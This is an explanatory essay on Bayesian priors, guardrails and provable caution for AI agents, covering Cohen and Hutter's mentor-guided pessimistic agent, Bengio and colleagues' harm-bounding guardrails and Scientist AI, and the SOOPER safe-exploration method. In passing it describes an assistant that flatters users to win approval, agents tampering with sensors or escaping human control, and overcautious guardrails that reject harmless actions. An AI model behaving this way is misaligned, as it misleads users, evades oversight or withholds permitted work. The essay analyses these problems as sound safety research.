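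A time limit also excludes opponents that can compute more than the agent. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for every computable predictor there is another, computable in about the same time, that confidently predicts the opposite. If the world behaves as this rival predicts, the first predictor's losses may exceed the rival's by an unlimited amount. Adding the rival to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged class has a new rival. An attacker who can run a copy of the agent's predictor could be such a rival.

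**A catch-all hypothesis**, as philosophers of science call "none of the above", lets the agent admit that its list may be incomplete. Suppose the agent in the running example gives the catch-all a probability of 0.02 and scales down everything else to make room. If the procedure fails with probability q when the catch-all is true, the expected payoff of running it is

1 − 50 × (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × q) = 0.51 − q

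The agent runs the procedure if q is below 0.51 and declines if it is above. But the catch-all is only the claim that every named hypothesis is false, which doesn't determine q.

Bayes' rule has the same gap, because nobody can say what probability the catch-all gave the data. Suppose the catch-all starts at 1%, and the named hypotheses together gave the data a probability of one in a thousand. The catch-all's probability rises to 83% if it gave the data a probability of 1/2, but falls to about one in 100,000 if it gave them a probability of one in a million.

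The designer could make up a rule for the catch-all, such as that every run has an even chance of failing. Suppose the only named hypothesis predicts success on each run with 99% probability. Two failures at the start then raise the catch-all's probability from 1% to 96%, so it works as an alarm. Ten successes at the start would instead lower it to about 1 in 92,000, and the catch-all would then give almost no warning when an unprecedented failure arrives. The set of mixtures in the previous section needs no such rule because it allows the last 5% to predict anything, but this leaves the agent open to invented disasters.

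**The class of all computable worlds** leaves out the least. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to it for Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without having goals of its own. Its hypotheses are causal models of any length, written in language, mathematics or code, and its prior favours short ones. The paper assumes that at least one of these models is correct, arguing that such a class can express every known scientific model. This is much safer than assuming that a short list contains a correct model. But the paper's safety guarantee is relative to what the data and prior imply, and the paper leaves open whether these are enough to recognise the relevant dangers.

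An AI system also cannot add up the predictions of all programs, because no computer can always tell which programs will ever produce output. Lopez-Wild's result rules out using a merely finitely additive prior instead.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest measuring a program's length on a machine that already has access to everything its designers know. A few words can then specify the text of *Hamlet*. A failure that takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch may take only about 20 bits to look up in a database of a million past accidents, which raises its weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to about one in a million. This helps with catastrophes that resemble something on record, but a failure that combines details in a new way still needs a full description.

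### When the truth is missing from the class

A class is misspecified if it contains no correct hypothesis. Bayes' rule does not reveal this, because it only compares the members of the class with one another. Bengio and colleagues note in their work on a Bayesian oracle that, with independent data from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth.

The hypothesis closest to the truth may still be dangerous. Suppose a procedure fails on 5% of its runs, where each run brings a gain of 1 and each failure a loss of 50. The agent considers only failure rates of 1% and 20%. After 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the evidence favours 1% over 20% by more than 10²² to one. The agent becomes practically certain of 1%, so it expects to gain 0.5 per run, but it loses 1.5 per run on average.

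An engineer could detect this error without knowing the true rate. If the failure rate were 1%, the probability of 50 or more failures in 1,000 runs would be less than 10⁻¹⁸. Besides applying Bayes' rule, it is therefore useful to check whether the best hypothesis predicts the data well in absolute terms. This check can't reveal a missing catastrophe that has not yet left a trace in the data.

Learning with a large class can also fail when the data contain errors. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) describes a case with one good rule, which starts with a weight of 1/10, and an infinite list of worse ones, whose weights shrink only slightly faster than 1/n down the list. Some labels are wrong, so even the good rule makes mistakes on the examples, but there are so many worse rules that some happen to fit the wrong labels too.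 Under a standard way of reweighting the rules, the good rule's weight can approach 0 as the amount of data grows.

This is a drawback of weights that shrink slowly, which otherwise protect distant hypotheses. A learner can avoid the problem by selecting the rule that minimises the error rate on the examples plus a penalty much like Wilson's. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* proves that such a learner will probably end up close to the best rule in a countable class.

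The problem is harder when an agent's own actions determine what it observes. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that settle into behaviour that produces data seeming to justify it. Suppose an assistant's hypotheses don't distinguish between an accurate answer and one the user approves of. When it flatters the user and gets approval, it takes the approval as evidence that its answer was accurate, so it keeps flattering, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

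Xu and colleagues tested language models from six families and report that the boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour matched their predictions. The match is some evidence for their theory, but other internal causes might produce the same behaviour. They propose designing an agent's hypothesis class so that no belief it can hold would make unsafe behaviour look best. This deliberately gives some hypotheses a probability of 0, so if one of them is true, the safety measure has made the agent misspecified. By contrast, the infra-Bayesian approach that Aryal and colleagues tested allows hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed.

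### What carries over to neural networks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes down their hypothesis class or their prior. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A billion parameters of 16 bits each have at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the class is finite. But the formula for a finite class then requires about 1.1 trillion examples when ε = δ = 0.01. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than this formula requires, so something must lead training to favour some functions over others.

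Wilson argues that neural networks generalise because they combine a very flexible hypothesis class with a mild preference for simple solutions. His bound works with any prior chosen before seeing the data, including one that favours networks whose files compress well. With such a prior, if a trained network compresses to one megabyte, about 277 million independent examples are enough to guarantee that its true error rate exceeds its measured one by at most 0.1. This explains how a huge network can generalise at all, but it does not reveal the network's own prior, which may be quite different from the one in the bound.

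Other researchers have tried to measure the network's own bias toward some functions over others. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set the parameters of small networks at random and recorded which true-or-false functions resulted. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, largely regardless of how they drew the parameters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same pattern as a recurring finding, in which complex functions get exponentially less probability. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter settings produce functions that much narrower networks can also compute.

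If this pattern extends to large systems, they will give very little probability to failures that depend on an elaborate coincidence, much as the universal prior does. But that is a considerable extrapolation. *Solomonoff induction* expresses doubt that the measured bias is a useful stand-in for the universal prior, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines why networks can fit even the errors in their data and still predict well, and finds that several explanations all postulate a hidden bias towards simplicity. A language model's probabilities also depend on its training text, so it may assign a higher probability to a complicated accident that fills many reports than to a simple one that nobody has described.

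Results A and B still limit any probability distribution a network represents, but the network's answers may not form one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that in practice their predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. Suppose someone asks a network about 10,000 mutually exclusive failures, one at a time, and it gives each a probability of 0.001. The network seems equally cautious about all of them, but its answers add up to 10, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can add up to at most 1. A reviewer should therefore also ask the network for the probability that at least one of the failures happens, and compare that answer with the sum.

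## Safety guarantees for cautious AI agents

Cohen and Hutter prove that a designer can make their agent almost certain not to cause a given unprecedented catastrophe, even if nobody can describe that catastrophe. This theorem is compatible with result A because any one setting of the agent covers only some of the catastrophes on an infinite list.

### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent has a countable class of world-models and a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers trust. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a number β, also between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent:

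1. updates the weights of its world-models by Bayes' rule and ranks the models by weight
2. takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β
3. works out, for each policy, the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts
4. follows the policy for which this worst case is best, or asks the mentor to choose the next action.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights. It calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world, and asks the mentor whenever this exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its own worst case is 0, since every policy might then earn nothing.

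In the running example, an agent with β = 0.95 considers only the hypothesis of no failure, which has a weight of 0.99, so it runs the procedure. With β = 0.992 it also considers failure 1, whose payoff of −49 makes it decline or ask. With β = 1 − 10⁻⁹ it considers the first 24 failures and ignores the rest, which together have a weight below one in a billion. In each case, the agent ignores the tail beyond a threshold and applies the maxmin rule to the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor runs the procedure and nothing goes wrong, Bayes' rule eliminates every failure hypothesis, and the agent becomes willing to run it too.

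Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β below 1, the probability that the agent asks its mentor approaches 0 and the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin. The proof assumes that the agent's classes contain the true world and the mentor's true policy. It gives no bound on how long either result takes, and traps rule out a general bound on regret.

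The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let μ be the true world-model, and let E be an event that has never happened, such as "someone runs procedure 7". Let μ_E be a world-model that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. If w(μ_E) is its prior weight, then

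P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The event doesn't have to be harmful, and the bound does not cover actions that the mentor chooses. The proof has four steps:

- Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict everything equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays constant.
- If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the other models cannot reach β without it, so the agent has to consider it.
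- While the agent considers μ_E, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a better worst case, or asks the mentor if there is none.
- Misleading data could lower the weight of μ, and that of μ_E with it. But the probability that the weight of the true model ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. For μ_E to fall to 1 − β, both weights must shrink by a factor of w(μ_E)/(1 − β), which gives the bound.

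If β = 1 − 10⁻⁹ and μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, the agent causes E with probability at most 0.001. If the prior weight is one in a trillion, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Cohen and Hutter let the class contain every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. If a program can detect E within slightly tighter limits, the class automatically contains μ_E, so nobody has to write down E or recognise it when it happens. The hypothesis that running procedure 7 ends all reward covers every failure the procedure might contain, so the agent does not need a separate hypothesis for each.

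### At most ten million events

An agent that can run endlessly many different procedures faces an infinite list of such events. Suppose its designers accept a probability of at most δ that it causes one of the events the guarantee covers. The theorem then requires

w(μ_E) ≥ (1 − β) / δ

Result A implies that at most δ/(1 − β) world-models can have that much weight, which is ten million for β = 1 − 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01. The proof covers all these events together with the same δ, because the agent can cause any of them only if the weight of μ falls too far. But for every event beyond the limit, the theorem allows a probability above δ.

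Cohen and Hutter state their result for β approaching 1. For each event, some β is high enough, but no single β below 1 is high enough for every event. The designers must choose β without knowing which event will matter. Setting β to 1 would not help, because the agent would then always have to consider a world in which all reward is about to end, so it would leave every decision to the mentor.

If the prior favours short descriptions, the guarantee covers only events with very short descriptions. Suppose each extra bit in the description of E halves w(μ_E), and the agent is almost certain of everything else about the world. With the same β and δ, the guarantee covers only events that can be described in 23 bits or fewer, about three bytes. To cover an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the designers would have to set β within about 10⁻³⁰³ of 1.

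One broad event can include infinitely many narrower ones. "Someone runs an untested procedure" covers every procedure on the list, but it stops protecting the agent as soon as anyone runs one of them. "The agent does something its mentor would never do" protects it for longer. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of this event also approaches 0 as β approaches 1. If the mentor would never cause a catastrophe, the agent then avoids every catastrophe on the list. But μ_E has to include a description of what the mentor would never do. If describing a human mentor's limits takes a million bits, β has to be within about 10⁻³⁰¹'⁰³² of 1.

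### What experience with the mentor changes

Cohen and Hutter suggest that a low prior weight on the true world matters less than it seems. The mentor could choose all the actions for a while, and the agent could start with the resulting weights. By then the true world might have a large weight.

If a million candidate worlds start with equal shares of the prior, the true world and all its variants together have only a millionth of the weight, so the guarantee above covers at most ten events instead of ten million. Experience can eliminate the rival worlds and restore the limit of ten million.

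It does not help with the ratio between μ_E and μ, which stays constant as long as E has not happened. Suppose experience raises the weight of μ from one in a million to 0.5. The table shows how the bound changes for two events, again with β = 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| Ratio of μ_E to μ | Bound before the experience | Bound after it |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| One in a trillion | 1,000,000,000 | 2,000 |

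The experience turns a useless bound for the first event into a good one. The bound for the second event would still be about 1,000 even if the agent became almost certain of μ, however long the mentor stayed in charge. By result A, every infinite list contains events like the second.

### Bounding the risk of one action

In their work on a Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues study a guardrail that rejects an action proposed by another system if the action's estimated probability of harm is above some limit. Averaging over theories can badly underestimate that probability, as in the earlier example of a committee with one pessimistic member, so they look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious.

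One bound assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and adopts the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the true theory has the highest weight. Another theory can then have the highest product only if it gives harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does, so the guardrail no longer underestimates the risk.

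Nobody knows beforehand how much data is enough. The bound also requires that different theories predict different observations, and theories that disagree only about an untried procedure don't meet this condition.

Their other bounds hold even when the observations depend on one another and on the agent's actions. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that this bound can hardly be improved. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives it a probability of 100%. The true theory's weight drops to about 0.0005, and it stays there if both theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations.

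Dividing by this lowest possible weight gives a bound on harm, but the bound is usually too high to be useful. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million. A theory that predicts harm with certainty then raises the bound to 100,000, even if its posterior weight is only one in a thousand.

A better guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Its risk estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. In the committee example, it keeps all ten equally credible members if α is 0.1 or lower, so it estimates the risk at the pessimist's 40% instead of the average of about 4%. If the limit is 10%, it rejects an action that a guardrail using the average would allow.

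This estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × P(the true theory)

where P is the prior. For α = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, the true theory must have a prior weight above one in ten million, and fewer than ten million theories can have that much. Cohen and Hutter need enough weight on an imaginary world in which E is fatal, whereas this guardrail needs enough weight on the theory that is actually true. Either way, a single setting cannot cover an infinite class.

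A small α can also make the guardrail too restrictive. In the earlier example, the hypothesis that a procedure first fails on run 1,001 had a prior probability of one in two million. With δ = 0.01, α must be below five in a billion to guarantee that the guardrail keeps that hypothesis. If the designers give the same prior probability to a first failure on each earlier run, then before each of the first 1,001 runs the guardrail keeps a hypothesis under which that run is certain to fail. It therefore rejects all of these runs, even if somebody else has already made hundreds of successful runs.

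The same bound also helps guard against sensor tampering. One theory might define harm by what actually happens, and another by what a sensor records. While the sensor works, no data can favour either theory. With a small enough α, both remain under consideration, so if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject an attempt to tamper even when none has occurred before.

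### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a list of ten 0s and 1s, which the agent can see. A hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a 1, and each actual reward varies around that average. The agent starts by giving each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists the same probability.

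The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set at about the average reward expected from the best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts for up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and compared the new guardrails with two others, one that used the average probability of harm and one that had access to the hidden list.

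With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both deaths and reward. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the one with a low α, although the data here were not independent.

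Even the guardrail that used the true risk of each action allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion is about 93%.

Each hidden list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem with δ = 0.01 requires an α below about 1/100,000. The theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024, so it doesn't support settings in the middle of the range from 0 to 1. The overcaution, however, appears as α approaches the values for which the theorem holds. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

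A guardrail with a large α gave an estimate at least as high as the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer actions. It usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. An average over all actions can therefore hide the errors that matter most, which are those about dangerous actions.

The experiment also avoids the problem of infinite lists because it has only 1,024 theories. They all have the same known prior weight, and one of them is always true, so a single α can satisfy the condition whichever one is true. With infinitely many theories, no α above 0 could.

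### Scientist AI and the posterior it trusts

A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to estimate the posterior, and the network's errors might hide a danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a July 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, examines this risk for Scientist AI. Their training method rewards the network for matching the posterior that follows from a fixed prior and dataset, and never for what happens after people use its answers. The training therefore gives the network no incentive to steer events.

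The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the log-odds of H if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if the system withholds it. A rise of 0.1 in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) makes the odds of H about 10% higher. If the rise reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

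The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount over the whole period of use. It groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a group. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

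The proof only adds up the groups, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

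The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the number depends heavily on that assumption. If 1% of predictors had a network flaw that caused them to misjudge all 10,000 replies, the share would be 1%. The paper accepts that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training score. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

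Even a perfect predictor would leave another gap, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities. Suppose the posterior gives H a probability of one in a million if the system stays silent, and releasing some answer adds one in a trillion because of a catastrophe the posterior neglects. The odds of H rise by only about one part in a million, so the system releases the answer. If the neglected catastrophe is real, the answer causes it, yet the predictor is still safe by the theorem's definition. By result A, any posterior over an infinite list of exclusive catastrophes must give nearly all of them probabilities of one in a trillion or less.

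H is a single broad event, so engineers cannot hide a danger from this guardrail by describing it in finer detail. But the paper avoids infinite log-odds by treating every probability below some small fixed number as equal to that number, so any change in the probability of H below that level counts as no change.

The paper also defines a standard called "epistemic caution", which a predictor fails on a question if it gives an answer a probability near 0 or 1 when the posterior does not. At a tolerance of 0.02, for example, it fails if it puts the probability of harm below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues show that, with enough training, the share of people's questions on which the predictor fails approaches 0. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of questions.

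This is less reassuring for rare catastrophes, for two reasons. First, according to the paper, the predictor may remain overconfident on unusual questions, which may well include questions about unprecedented dangers. Second, the standard compares the predictor only with the posterior. If the posterior gives a real hazard a probability of one in a trillion, a predictor that practically rules the hazard out passes the test at any tolerance normally used.

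Small risks can also accumulate. If the limit is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, the guardrail releases them all. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 8,100, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to almost 1%. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the guardrail keeps the total within bounds when it uses the exact posterior. The paper suggests a fixed risk budget for the whole period of use, but leaves the details to future work. The paper also assumes that giving no answer is safer, which might be wrong if someone is asking how to stop an accident.

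### Falling back on a policy known to be safe

Designers can sometimes avoid spreading probability over catastrophes by starting from behaviour they already know is safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, SOOPER, that lets an agent learn in this way. The designers supply a cautious policy, which they might obtain from a simulator or past data, and a limit on the expected cost of each episode.

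Before each new action, the agent adds up the costs so far in the episode. It then adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the safe policy from then on. If the budget is 10, the agent has used 4 and the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the agent switches to the safe policy. (The full rule gives later costs less weight.)

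The agent tries riskier behaviour only in a model of the world that it learns as it goes. A simulated episode ends whenever the real agent would have to switch to the safe policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations that the model predicts poorly, so that real experience will improve the model there.

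Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the best safe reward shrinks towards 0 as the number of episodes grows. In simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a slightly wrong simulator, SOOPER stayed within its budget every time.

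They also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five separate training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the safe policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

Result A does not restrict this guarantee in the same way, because the agent keeps a set of plausible models and prepares for the worst of them instead of dividing a prior among them. The safe policy can also protect the agent from dangers that nobody has listed. In the running example, declining would be such a policy, as long as it is safe.

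The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The safe policy has to meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and the model's error estimates have to be right. Wendl and colleagues also assume that the world responds smoothly, with a known limit on how much a small change in an action can alter the result. That excludes a material that behaves normally up to some untested load and then breaks. If the agent exceeds that load, the safe policy may no longer be able to keep it safe.

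The budget also limits only the average over episodes. If a collision counts for 1,000 and the budget is 10, the agent can collide in about 1% of episodes and still comply. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that an agent avoids particular states with high probability, and how it could learn without a reset after each episode. Both problems matter for permanent catastrophes, after which no reset is possible.

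### Questions to ask about a guarantee

Someone who has to judge a claim that an agent is provably cautious can ask:

- Does one setting cover every danger, or does each danger need its own? If each needs its own, the developer should state the setting in use and the smallest prior weight that it covers. A statement that the risk approaches 0 as some parameter approaches 1 does not answer this.
- Whose probabilities does the guarantee use? A bound on harm in the true world is worth more than a bound according to the agent's own posterior, which may have missed the hazard.
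- What has to be true before the agent starts? The developer should say which worlds the hypothesis class leaves out and which observation, short of a catastrophe, would reveal that the true world is one of them.
- How long does the guarantee last, and how many copies of the agent does it cover? A limit for each action needs a matching limit for the whole period of use.
- What happens when the agent refuses to act? It may ask a person, stay silent or switch to another policy, and somebody has to show that this is safe in the situations where refusals are likely.
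- How useful is the agent at the settings for which the proof holds? Test results from looser settings do not show this.
- What does the real system calculate? If a neural network replaces the exact posterior, the developer needs evidence about its errors on the most dangerous actions, including actions that another AI system has chosen because the network underestimates their risk.
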